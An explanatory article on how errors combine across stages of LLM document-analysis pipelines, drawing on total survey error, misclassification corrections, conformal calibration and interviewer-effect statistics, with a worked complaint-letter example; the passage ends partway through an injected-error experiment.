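# Accounting for compounding errors in multi-stage LLM analysis pipelines

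## What these pipelines do, and how survey statisticians classify error

A multi-stage LLM analysis pipeline is a fixed chain of steps, most of them calls to a large language model (LLM), that turns a set of documents into a figure, a table or a written summary. Organisations build these pipelines when they have more text than their staff could read, such as customer complaints, interview transcripts or social media posts. Each step can introduce errors, which become part of the input to later steps. The people who receive the final figure usually see none of the intermediate outputs used to produce it. The aggregate error is the difference between the final figure and the true one.

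Survey statisticians faced a version of this problem long before language models. A survey figure also depends on a chain that includes a list of people, a questionnaire, interviewers, coders and a data file. Statisticians use a method called total survey error to list the errors along that chain and estimate their combined effect. The method applies fairly well to LLM pipelines, although it fits badly in a few places that matter in practice.

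### From 100,000 letters to two pages

Suppose a manufacturer has 100,000 complaint letters and wants to know what share describe a safety hazard. That share is the target quantity. One person would need about 3,300 hours to read them all at two minutes a letter, so the company builds a pipeline.

The selection stage receives the whole archive, drops spam, duplicates and letters about other firms' products, and passes on the rest. An extraction stage receives one letter at a time and passes on a short record of the product, what happened and whether anyone got hurt. The classification stage receives that record, often without the letter, and returns yes or no for whether it describes a hazard. Ordinary code counts the answers. A grouping stage then sorts the yes records into types such as overheating or sharp edges. A summarising stage turns the counts and a handful of records into two pages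 for management, with the share of yes answers at the top.

A handoff is the point where one stage's output becomes the next stage's input. Information lost at a handoff is unavailable to every later stage that sees only the record. If the record reads "toaster stopped working" and omits the scorched worktop, even an excellent classifier can mark that letter correctly only by luck. The company also chooses a model, a prompt, an output format and a temperature (which controls how random the model's output is), and together these choices are called the configuration. Nobody at the company reads the individual answers.

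Analysts measure how often the classification stage is wrong by comparing its answers with gold labels, which are answers they treat as correct, usually from a careful human reader. Judged against these labels, a classifier's sensitivity (called recall in work on search) is the share of true cases it marks yes. Its specificity is the share of non-cases it marks no. Its precision is the share of items marked yes that are true cases.

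The error counts in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025) illustrate these ratios. The pipeline sorted 1,454 lines of English text with the verb *consider* into evaluative and non-evaluative uses. It found 637 of the 640 evaluative lines, a sensitivity of 99.5%, and rejected 803 of the 814 others, a specificity of 98.6%. Of the 648 lines it marked evaluative, 637 were correct, a precision of 98.3%. It made 14 mistakes, but its total was only eight lines too high because the three misses offset three of the 11 false alarms. The estimated share was 44.6%, against a true share of 44.0%. The error in the share depends on the difference between false alarms and misses, which an accuracy score doesn't measure because it counts both kinds of mistake alike.

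### Total survey error

The margin of error that newspapers print beside a poll covers only the chance variation in who is selected to respond. Survey researchers knew of many other sources of error and gradually built a single framework for all of them. *The total survey error framework*, a section of Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, dates the start of that work to the 1940s. The categories used today draw heavily on a textbook by Robert Groves and colleagues (second edition, 2009).

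The framework's two branches are representation, which concerns who or what the data stand for, and measurement, which concerns what the data record about them. In Salganik's example, a survey of French adults on online privacy, the researcher has to infer attitudes from answers, and then the population's attitudes from the respondents'. Either inference can fail while the other succeeds. For the complaint letters, measurement concerns whether a yes means that the letter describes a hazard, and representation concerns whether the letters that got an answer match the letters the company cares about.

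Errors on both branches come in two forms. Suppose a team repeats the same survey 1,000 times. The distance between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth is the bias, and the spread of the estimates around their own average is the variance. The usual overall measure, mean squared error, combines the two. Write *t* for the true value, *e* for one estimate and *m* for the average estimate over all repetitions. The error *e* − *t* equals (*e* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*). Square it, average over the repetitions, and the cross term disappears, because *e* − *m* averages to zero:

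mean squared error = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*e* − *m*)² = bias² + variance

A method that runs two percentage points too high on average, with a standard deviation of one point, has a mean squared error of 5, compared with 9 for an unbiased method with a standard deviation of three points. The biased method is more accurate by this measure, which is why Salganik warns against caring about bias alone.

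How the error divides between bias and variance depends on what counts as a repetition. If the company fixes its configuration and runs all 100,000 letters again, the share will probably barely change, so nearly all the error is bias, and the rerun doesn't reveal it. If the company instead treats its prompt and model as one draw from the many it could reasonably have picked, part of the same error becomes variance, which it can detect by trying other prompts and models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) builds on this second view. Its framework, total evaluation error, covers reliability and leaves correctness to be checked against outside labels.

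*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the usual rule that random error mainly inflates variance and weakens observed associations, while systematic error distorts estimated means. The rule holds less well for yes/no questions about something rare. When few letters describe a hazard, mistakes that are equally likely on every letter produce more false alarms than misses. This raises the estimated share of letters that describe a hazard, even though the mistakes don't look systematic.

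A confidence interval expresses variance as a range. If the sampling were repeated many times, intervals calculated the same way would contain the true value a stated share of the time, usually 95%. If readers label 1,000 random letters and find hazards in 100, the standard 95% interval runs from about 8.1% to 11.9%. That range accounts only for chance in which letters were sampled. If the readers all misunderstood the word "hazard", they would get an interval of about the same width around the wrong number.

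### Six kinds of error

| Error | What goes wrong | In a survey | In the complaint-letter pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A random part stands in for the whole | Another 1,000 adults would have given a slightly different figure | To save money, the company runs only 5,000 random letters |
| Coverage | Relevant units never enter, or irrelevant and duplicate ones do | The phone list omits some households and includes businesses | Complaints made by web form never reach the archive; a letter scanned twice counts twice |
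| Nonresponse | A unit enters but yields no usable answer | Someone hangs up, or skips the question on income | The call times out, the model refuses, or the output is unreadable |
| Specification | The question does not match the concept | The question is about liking the president; the sponsor wants approval of the president's work | The prompt asks about injuries; the analyst wants any defect that could cause one |
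| Measurement | The answer is wrong | A household on food benefits reports none | The model marks "no" for a letter about a smell of burning |
| Processing | Error enters after the answer | A coder files a teacher under the wrong industry | A script misreads the answer field, or the summary states the wrong share |

Nonresponse is the easiest of these to count and, in LLM work, among the easiest to overlook, since a script can drop failed calls without anyone noticing. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), which used language models to simulate survey answers, gives an unusually complete tally. Of 9,000 scheduled calls, 8,911 gave valid output, 70 gave malformed output, 12 failed for technical reasons, five lacked an answer to an item and two contained impossible values. Manual review of the malformed and impossible outputs found no refusals. Only about 1% of calls were lost,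 but the four groups of calls with notably low validity all came from one model, under one wording of the prompt, in the simulations of older people. That matters because the study was about a difference between age groups. In the complaint pipeline, a 1% loss would be 1,000 letters. It could move the share by at most about one percentage point, which matters far more if the share is 2% than if it is 40%.

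Survey researchers have only recently compared kinds of error on a common scale to see which dominates. *The Anatomy and Evolution of Survey Error* (Meyer, Mittag and colleagues, 2026) links more than two decades of the survey behind official US income and poverty statistics to administrative records, and examines 18 variables on income and benefit receipt. The bias exceeded 40% for nearly half of them. The largest source of bias was respondents who received money and failed to report it, not nonresponse, which has traditionally worried survey producers most. An earlier study, *An empirical total survey error decomposition using data combination*, compared payments by two large transfer programmes in New York State with three household surveys, and also found that measurement error was by far the largest component of error.

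The sizes of these errors do not carry over to a model reading letters, which lacks people's reasons to underreport benefits, but two of the mechanisms probably do. Statistical agencies fill in missing answers from the answers of people who responded, and Meyer and colleagues found that underreporting spread into the filled-in values, much as a bad extraction spreads into a classification. They also found that absolute error, which adds up individual mistakes without letting them cancel, tended to rise over the years even where the net bias held steady, so the totals alone would not have revealed the decline in accuracy. Measuring these errors required a second set of records that showed what people had really received.

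### Where the analogy strains

In a survey, an interviewer asks a question, a respondent answers it, and a coder sorts the answer into a category. Because these are different people, a survey organisation can study each separately by swapping interviewers, reinterviewing respondents or having two coders code the same answers. A model that classifies a letter resembles all three at once, so its output alone does not show whether an error arose in interpreting the question, reading the letter or choosing the category.

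How to classify the error is therefore a matter of judgement. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), the report of a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), treats a model's mistakes in coding open-ended answers as processing error. That suits a survey, where a person has already answered the question and the model only codes the answer. But someone who writes a complaint letter hasn't answered the company's question, so the model's reading of the letter is the first answer to it. A wrong reading is better classed as measurement error, with processing error kept for later mistakes in parsing, merging and summarising.

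These pipelines also lack the variety of a survey with 200 interviewers, where some of the interviewers' individual biases cancel out. One model with one prompt applies the same biases to all 100,000 letters, so adding more letters doesn't average them out.

The archive's completeness is the other awkward point. A pipeline that processes every letter takes a census, so it has no sampling error and its conventional margin of error is zero. Real censuses show how little comfort that is. Tam and Holmberg (2026), in *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods*, score a person as correct only if the census both counts that person and assigns the right home address. With *I* equal to 1 for a person the census counts and 0 otherwise, and *D* equal to 1 for a wrong address, the error for each person is

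(1 − *I*) + *I* × *D*

The first term covers people the census missed, and the second covers people it recorded in the wrong place. In Australia, roughly 5% of the population is away from their usual residence on census night, including many students and fly-in workers. Recording them where they sleep that night doesn't change the national total, but it distorts the local counts that governments use to allocate money.

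The formula carries over directly, since a letter is correct only if it reached the classifier and got the right label. Ignoring duplicates and stray letters, the error in the count of hazard letters is at most the number of letters missed or mislabelled. It is often much smaller because misses and false alarms offset each other. In a breakdown by product, they don't offset each other if the misses fall on one product and the false alarms on another.

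### Earlier extensions of the scheme

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) adapted total survey error to digital traces, the posts, clicks and searches that people leave on online platforms. As with an archive of letters, nobody asked these people a question, so not mentioning a problem doesn't mean they didn't have one. A customer who saw sparks may write only about a refund. Even if every letter were read correctly, the result would be the share of letters that describe a hazard, which can differ from the share of customers who encountered one.

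Sen and colleagues also noted that a researcher with full access to a platform has something like a census of it, but that the query used to select relevant material can still introduce error. A search for "Trump" returns posts about Melania Trump and people playing a trump card, and it misses posts that refer only to "the president". Later filtering can remove irrelevant items, so low precision is usually repairable, but no later stage can restore what the query never collected. The missed posts may also come disproportionately from one group, such as teenagers who use other words for the same person. The selection stage of a document pipeline has the same asymmetry, and even a classifier with perfect sensitivity cannot find relevant documents that were never passed to it.

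A second extension, *Total simulated survey error* (2026), by Sen and a different group of co-authors, covers surveys in which language models play the respondents. According to the summary in *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026), the scheme attributes error to the stages of designing a simulation. In its test case on voting in the 2024 US election, including attitudes such as party identification in the description given to the model had the strongest and most consistent effect on performance. Suchecki and Florès's own experiment suggests caution in judging such systems by averages. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from one real person's survey profile. The synthetic answers correlated at 0.55 to 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for a profile, but at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the actual person's answer.

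The AAPOR task force assessed the risk of AI in survey work by role. It rated the risk as manageable when AI writes questions or reports, because people can inspect what it wrote, and as high when AI acts as an interviewer, respondent or analyst. It gave its only "very high" rating to AI as a workflow, where one system performs several tasks in a row and the researcher receives a dataset and a summary without seeing the decisions in between. The task force considered this arrangement still rare in survey practice. A document pipeline resembles it, although the pipeline's steps are fixed in advance.

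Rothschild and colleagues judge each use of an LLM by its validity, performance, sensitivity and reliability. By "sensitivity" they mean how much the results change when the prompt, data or model changes, not the share of true cases found. They write that in multi-stage work, early differences can compound as they pass through later steps, and that the best model for a single task may do less well in a chain. They present the criteria as a checklist without universal thresholds, and the checklist does not provide a number for the joint error of five stages.

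### Two meanings of "no human checks the outputs"

When a company reports that no human checks individual outputs, it may mean that nobody reads most of them, although someone could. In that case, staff can draw an audit sample, a set of letters chosen at random with known probabilities, give each letter a gold label, and use the error in the sample to estimate the overall error. Tam and Holmberg describe the same situation for a census, where a follow-up survey establishes the truth for a sample of people. They contrast it with the more favorable case in which a benchmark exists for everyone.

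In simulations on Australian census data, Tam and Holmberg found severe bias in some subgroup estimates when the people missing from the census also tended to be missing from the follow-up sample. Adjusting for who had failed to respond to the census removed about 90% of that bias. The equivalent here is a faded scan of a letter that the model could not parse and that the human reader also sets aside. Unless the audit keeps track of such letters, it will make the pipeline look better than it is.

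In the other situation, no human labels exist. Confidentiality rules may forbid staff from reading the letters, the letters may be in a language no one on staff knows, or the result may feed an automatic decision before anyone could look at it. An overseer can still count failed calls, rerun the pipeline and compare models. But these comparisons are only between model outputs, so they will not reveal an error that all the models share in the same direction. Partly for this reason, the AAPOR task force warns against relying on "LLMs all the way down". It suggests targeted sampling or periodic audits for lower-risk work where line-by-line review is too much work.

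Rothschild and colleagues point out that when a model fills in the answer a missing respondent would have given, nobody can know whether it is right, because the true answer was never observed. By contrast, a person can usually read a complaint letter and decide how to label it, although careful readers will disagree about some letters. Reading 500 letters at two minutes each takes about 17 hours, so many organisations that have no labels could produce some within a week.

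## Theory: how errors from several stages combine

With a few hundred gold labels, the company can estimate how often its pipeline misreads a letter, but management wants to know how far the reported share is from the true one. Most of the formulas that link the misreading rate to this difference are older than language models, and all are short enough to work through by hand.

### One classifier and some missing answers

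Let *p* be the true share of letters that describe a hazard. The letters marked yes are the hazards that the classifier catches plus its false alarms, so on average

reported share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 letters (10%) describe a hazard. The pipeline gives no usable answer for 8,000 letters, and 2,000 of these (25%) describe a hazard, perhaps because customers who had a fire write longer letters that exceed a length limit. On the remaining 92,000 letters, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 95%. Both rates are measured by comparing the final answer with the full letter, so they include errors caused by information lost in the extraction stage.

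| Letters | Number | Marked yes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, usable answer | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| No hazard, usable answer | 84,000 | 4,200 |
| Hazard, no usable answer | 2,000 | – |
| No hazard, no usable answer | 6,000 | – |

The pipeline reports 11,400 hazards in 92,000 letters, or 12.4%. The standard margin of error for a random sample of that size is 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who treated that margin as the total uncertainty would rule out the true figure of 10%.

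The error of 2.4 points is the sum of two errors with opposite signs. The missing answers lower the share among answered letters to 8.7%, which is 1.3 points too low, and the classifier's mistakes then raise it by 3.7 points. If engineers recovered all the missing letters but didn't fix the classifier, the pipeline would report 13.5%, which is further from the truth. If a script wrongly counted every failed call as a no, the figure would be 11.4%, which is closer to the truth only by accident. So engineers can't tell from a change in the final figure whether a repair made it more accurate.

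The classifier is right on 94.6% of the letters it answers, but 4,200 of the 11,400 records it passes to the grouping stage, or 37%, do not describe a hazard. Letters without a hazard are so numerous that even a 5% false-alarm rate produces many false positives. A table of hazard types built from those records could be badly wrong even if the grouping stage made no mistakes.

The direction of the classifier's bias depends on how common hazards are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the share at which misses and false alarms balance:

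(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

The raw share is too high on average below that point and too low above it. For the letters, that point is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third. If a company's true share were one third, the classifier would give the right total even if it made thousands of mistakes.

These errors also distort trends. Under the same formula, a one-point change in the true share moves the reported share by only sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.85 points. If the company fixed every product and hazard letters stopped coming, the pipeline would still report a share of 5%.

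### Undoing the classifier's errors

Someone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for *p*:

corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced it for disease screening and showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people are ill. Applied to the letters, the correction gives (0.124 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 8.7%. That is exactly the share of hazards among the letters that got an answer, but it is 1.3 points below the true share among all letters, because the formula contains no information about the 8,000 letters that got no answer.

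*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects an estimate of HIV prevalence for both test errors and missing results. Of 244 pregnant participants in an East African health survey, 225 took a rapid HIV test and 12 of them (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, and correcting for these error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%. The 19 people who refused the test were, on average, younger and more educated, and more likely to report exchanging sex for cash. To account for these differences, the paper reweights the tested participants to resemble the full group, which raises the uncorrected estimate to 5.4% and the corrected one to 2.5%.

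The reweighting works only if the recorded characteristics account for the link between refusing and having HIV. The company could likewise reweight its answered letters by length and product. If letters about fires fail more often even among long letters about toasters, some of the 1.3 points will remain. Without such information, the company can only put bounds on what the missing letters contain.

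The corrected figure is also much less certain than the raw one. Write *r* for the reported share, *c* for the corrected share, *se* and *sp* for sensitivity and specificity, *n* for the number of letters classified, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of labelled letters with and without a hazard. The variance of the corrected share is approximately

[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *c*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *c*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*m*₀ ] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)²

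Suppose readers label 500 random letters from those that got an answer, find about 43 hazards, and estimate the two rates at 90% and 95%. The margin of error becomes 2.3 points, more than ten times the naive one. The 92,000 machine-read letters contribute about 1% of the variance, and uncertainty about specificity contributes more than 80%. Lee and colleagues note that once a model has classified enough items, the width of the interval depends only on the labelled ones. They suggest labelling a small pilot set, perhaps ten items of each kind, to decide which kind to label more of. In the HIV example, specificity was estimated from 32 people without the virus, and the estimate of 2.4% had a standard error of 3.7 points.

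With very few labels, the formula can return impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an LLM judge, a language model that grades or checks another model's output, to estimate how often recommendation systems suggest films and products that are not in the catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. An equally unstable estimate is harder to notice when it falls between 0 and 100%.

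The opposite problem arises when a checker rarely flags anything. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) screened conversations of AI agents that carry out transactions, and caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and rescaling a count of zero cannot recover the number of defects missed. If such a judge flags one conversation in ten, the formula puts the true defect rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. The paper treats that range as an order-of-magnitude estimate, partly because it measures sensitivity across kinds of defect, while the formula requires sensitivity per conversation turn.

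The divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that is equally likely to return yes for a hazard and a non-hazard. When *J* is 0, the reported share contains no information about the true share. Because the variance contains 1/*J*², a classifier with a *J* of 0.2 inflates the same uncertainty about 18 times as much as one with a *J* of 0.85.

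Error rates can also vary between groups of documents. Suppose 10% of kettle letters and 10% of toaster letters describe a hazard. Sensitivity is 90% for both, but specificity is 95% for kettles and 92% for toasters, because harmless complaints about toasters mention burning more often. The raw shares flagged as hazards are 13.5% for kettles and 16.2% for toasters. If the company corrects both with the kettle rates, it gets 10% and 13.2%, and the false gap widens from 2.7 to 3.2 points.

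*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this happens with real models. When judges marked two models' answers to biology questions, one judge had a *J* of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A correction that used error rates measured on one model's answers for both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. In Fiedler's simulations, sharing error rates in this way could also leave a comparison worse than no correction.

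Users of the method often have to assume that this variation is small. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a model's error rates from 164 labelled pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, then applied them to 65,704 pairs. The paper lists as an assumption that sensitivity and specificity are constant across all those pairs. This assumption is strong for a document archive, because letters differ in length, language and product, and the classifier's yes and no answers do not show where it makes more errors.

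### From one stage to several

The 90% sensitivity in the example already combines two stages. If the extraction stage keeps the crucial detail in 95% of hazard letters, and the classifier marks yes on 95% of the records that contain it, both stages handle about 90% of hazard letters correctly. The usual way to extend this to more stages is to multiply their accuracies. Three stages that are each right 90% of the time would then all be correct on 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of documents, and five such stages on 59%.

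Multiplying the stages' accuracy rates is valid only if failures at different stages are independent. They often aren't, since a badly scanned letter can cause errors in both extraction and classification. When failures are concentrated on the same difficult letters, more of the other letters are processed without error. In the extreme case, all three stages fail on the same 10% of letters and the other 90% are processed correctly.

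The union bound gives the worst case without assuming that stages fail independently. The share of documents with at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the stages' failure rates, so three stages with failure rates of 10% go wrong on at most 30% of documents. The share reaches 30% only if no document fails at more than one stage.

| Pipeline | All stages right, lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
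|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stages, each 90% right | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| 5 stages, each 90% right | 50% | 59.0% | 90% |
| 5 stages, each 95% right | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |
| 10 stages, each 99% right | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |

In each row the independent figure, found by multiplication, lies near the bottom of the range. It is too pessimistic when stages tend to make errors on the same documents, though people sometimes present it as a neutral estimate.

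Multiplying the stages' accuracies gives the exact probability that all of them are correct, even if their errors are not independent, as long as each stage's accuracy is measured on documents that every earlier stage handled correctly. This follows from the definition of conditional probability. A developer who tests each stage alone on clean, hand-made inputs gets rates that are close to these but not the same, because documents that survive the earlier stages tend to be easier. Only an experiment on the full chain can measure the accuracy lost in handoffs between stages.

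The share of documents that every stage handles correctly can understate the share with a correct final answer, because a document can go wrong partway and still end with the right answer. A classifier that sees the original letter as well as the record can detect the scorched worktop that the record omitted. In a yes/no task, two mistakes can also cancel out. If three stages each pass on a yes or no, and each independently flips it by mistake 10% of the time, the final answer is right for 75.6% of documents, although only 72.9% had no flips.

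Cancellation across documents matters much more for a total. In the running example, the classifier gets 5.4% of the answered letters wrong, but the share is off by only 3.7 points because 800 misses offset 800 of the 4,200 false alarms. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 24 errors, eight in one direction and 16 in the other, and its estimated rate was off by four points. The offsetting improves only the total, and all 24 individual judgments are still wrong.

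### Calibrating on the worst stage

A developer who wants a target reliability for the whole chain can use the union bound in reverse, dividing the allowed failure rate equally among the stages. An overall failure rate of at most 10% across three stages allows about 3.3% for each. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. The overall limit holds however the stages' errors depend on each other, but the method can waste effort because it ignores that dependence and treats all stages as equally hard.

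Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, offers an alternative based on conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed success rate. Each stage gives a document a score that rises as the stage's answer fits less well. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run *n* held-out documents through the whole pipeline and record the score at every stage.
2. For each document, keep only the worst score.
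3. Sort these *n* scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here α is the failure rate the developer will tolerate. With 1,000 documents and α = 10%, it is the 901st score.
4. Accept a new document if its worst score is no higher than the threshold.

All the stages pass exactly when the worst one passes, so a guarantee for the worst score covers the whole chain, however the stages depend on one another. The proof requires the held-out and new documents to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new document's worst score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it falls among the first 901 at least 90% of the time. Exchangeability may fail if, for example, the held-out letters are from last winter and the new ones arrive after a product recall.

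Kotte tested the method on news sentences with three language models, all older and much smaller than those behind current chatbots. One finds names, one links each name to an encyclopedia entry, and one assigns each name a type, such as person or place. The target was 90% joint coverage, meaning that every stage passes on 90% of sentences. Calibrating each stage separately at 90% gave joint coverage of 86.5%, the Bonferroni correction gave 93.4%, and PASC gave 96.4%.

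The 86.5% coverage is far above the 72.9% that multiplication predicts. It is close to the coverage of the name-finding stage alone (86.0% in a separate check), so the later stages seldom failed on a sentence that had passed the first. When Kotte built artificial chains of up to six stages, coverage under separate calibration fell to about 53%, as multiplication predicts for independent stages.

PASC's 96.4% coverage is harder to interpret. With 1,000 calibration sentences, the theorem puts average coverage between 90% and 90.1%, unless many scores are tied. The method also produced 96.4% when the target was 95%, and only 76.6% when the target was 80%. Chance may account for some of this. But when Kotte reshuffled the calibration and test sentences, coverage of the name-finding stage rose from 86.0% to 90.2%. This suggests that the two sets differed and that exchangeability failed even within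 one news collection.

The scores also limit what "coverage" means. In the implementation, each score measures the model's lack of confidence in its own top answer, without using the gold label, so a sentence can pass every stage with a confident wrong answer. Scores computed against gold labels would strengthen the guarantee, but it would still apply to one document at a time. If at most 10% of letters contain an error, the share of hazard letters can still be off by up to ten points.

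### One model is one interviewer

Because one model with one prompt misreads similar letters in the same way, its mistakes don't average out over a larger archive. Survey statisticians met this problem in interviewers, each of whom words questions and records answers in a slightly personal way. Morris Hansen, William Hurwitz and Max Bershad published a model of such correlated errors in 1961, and Leslie Kish's work in the same decade gave statisticians a simple formula for them. If each interviewer conducts *m* interviews on average, the variance of a survey average grows by the factor

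1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ, as *Appendix A (Interviewer Design Effect)* in a guide to cross-cultural surveys defines it, is the share of the total variance in answers that comes from differences between interviewers. Dividing the number of interviews by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of interviews free of interviewer effects that would be equally informative.

Even a small ρ matters when each interviewer conducts many interviews. *The anchoring method*, a paper on estimating interviewer effects, cites a study of nine telephone surveys in which the average ρ ranged from 0.002 to 0.02. With 50 interviews per interviewer, those values multiply the variance by 1.10 and 1.98 respectively. For some state-level figures in a very large US health survey, the factor was ten or more. The paper also notes that hardly any of the more than 1,000 manuscripts based on that survey seem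 to have accounted for interviewer effects.

A pipeline with one configuration is like a survey in which a single interviewer conducts every interview. Suppose *m* = 100,000 and ρ = 0.001, which is half the lowest average in the telephone surveys. The factor is then about 101, and the effective sample size is about 990. Adding more letters barely helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1,000 here. The margin of error on the 12.4% is about 2 percentage points instead of 0.2.

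That value of ρ is a modest assumption. For a yes/no answer with a share near 12%, it means that the shares reported by different configurations have a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The company can't estimate ρ from a single configuration, just as researchers can't measure how interviewers differ from a survey with only one interviewer. It would have to give comparable letters to several configurations.

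Splitting the archive at random among ten configurations would raise the effective size to about 9,100 if their errors were unrelated. That condition is doubtful. *Large Language Models*, an econometric guide by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), argues that labels from different models are correlated because the models' training data overlap. Any error that all the configurations share is bias, which the interviewer formula leaves out.

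### When the answered letters are not a random subset

Missing letters can shrink the effective sample just as drastically. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity in 2018 that shows how. Let *f* be the fraction of letters that got an answer, σ the standard deviation of the true labels over the whole archive, and *d* the correlation, over all letters, between getting an answer and describing a hazard. Then

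share among answered letters − true share = *d* × √[(1 − *f*)/*f*] × σ

The identity holds for any archive because it is algebraic. The left-hand side equals the covariance between whether a letter gets an answer and whether it describes a hazard, divided by *f*, and the right-hand side rewrites that covariance as a correlation. In the running example, *f* is 0.92, σ is 0.3 and *d* is −0.147, which gives the −1.3 points seen earlier. The pipeline answered 92,000 letters, but its error is the same size as the typical error of a random sample of about 530 letters read without mistakes.

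The equivalent random sample size is *f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*d*², where *f* is the fraction of the archive covered and *d* is the correlation between being included and having the feature measured. For a given *d*, the size depends on this fraction and not on the number of documents. Suppose a search query collects 1% of the relevant posts on a platform, and the correlation between being collected and mentioning a hazard is only 0.005. The result is about as accurate as a random sample of 400 posts, whether the query collected ten thousand posts or two million. The conventional margin of error would shrink towards zero as the number of collected posts grew, but it would be centred on the wrong value. Meng's identity doesn't give the value of *d*, and estimating it takes some knowledge of the missing documents.

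### Labels inside a regression

Companies also use the labels to study relationships, such as whether hazard complaints cost more to settle or whether one factory produces more of them. Errors affect these estimates differently than they affect averages. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* simulates a regression of student performance on a score for how specific students' goals were, with a true slope of 0.50. When every score was one unit too high, the average score was badly wrong but the estimated slope was still 0.49. Random errors in the scores cut the slope to 0.29, a weakening that statisticians call attenuation.

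For a yes/no label, the earlier counts determine the size of the effect. Suppose hazard letters cost $100 more to settle than other letters. Among the letters that the pipeline marks yes, 63% describe a hazard, and among those it marks no, 1% do. If the classifier's mistakes are otherwise unrelated to cost, the measured difference is 62% of the true one, or about $62, so a manager would underestimate how much more hazard letters cost.

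Ludwig and colleagues show that when the label is the outcome, the estimated coefficient equals the true coefficient plus the coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same explanatory variables. If errors are more common for one product, season or region, the second term can weaken, exaggerate or reverse a relationship. The 2.7-point gap between toasters and kettles is an example, since the true difference was zero. High accuracy doesn't prevent this, because a few errors can all fall on one side of a comparison.

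Two tests by Ludwig and colleagues suggest that the problem is common in practice. They had five OpenAI models label 2019 financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news for a company, using nine prompts, and then related the labels to the company's later stock returns. The size, statistical significance and sometimes the sign of the coefficients depended on the model and prompt. Labeling 10,000 US congressional bills by policy topic produced similar variation. Since the texts and the stock returns stayed the same, at least some combinations of model and prompt must have given wrong answers.

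Bisbee and Spirling (2025) are less concerned. In *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, they argue that misclassification generally causes moderate attenuation and rarely overturns a conclusion, and that a researcher with gold labels can usually correct it. Their best case is a set of labels for politicians' parties in 11 countries, where the two parties were about equally common and mistakes were almost unrelated to party.

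That result depends largely on the even split. A classifier that errs on 10% of cases in each direction shrinks a coefficient by 20% when half the documents belong to the category, and by 51% when a tenth do. Hazard letters are closer to the second case. In Bisbee and Spirling's other example, offensive social media posts, three GPT models misread between 34% and 42% of one class but only about 15% of the other. Bisbee and Spirling warn that their correction can fail or inflate the estimate under this pattern.

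## Controlled experiments on what is lost between stages

To measure what is lost between stages, researchers run the whole pipeline and change one thing at a time. They insert a wrong number at a known place, hide the original document from later stages, or add a check between two stages. If everything else stays fixed, any difference in the results comes from that change.

### Following 346 wrong numbers

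In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a pipeline that turns company filings into short financial reports. A researcher stage extracts figures, an analyst stage calculates changes and ratios, a writer stage produces 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer stage checks the prose for internal consistency. Each later stage sees only the text that the previous stage passed on.

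The pipeline processed 140 questions. After the researcher stage, a script altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then checked the output of every stage. One was an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which had no access to the filings and could only flag figures that looked suspicious. The other was a script that compared the numbers with reference values.

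| Output examined | Flagged by the judge | Flagged by the script | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

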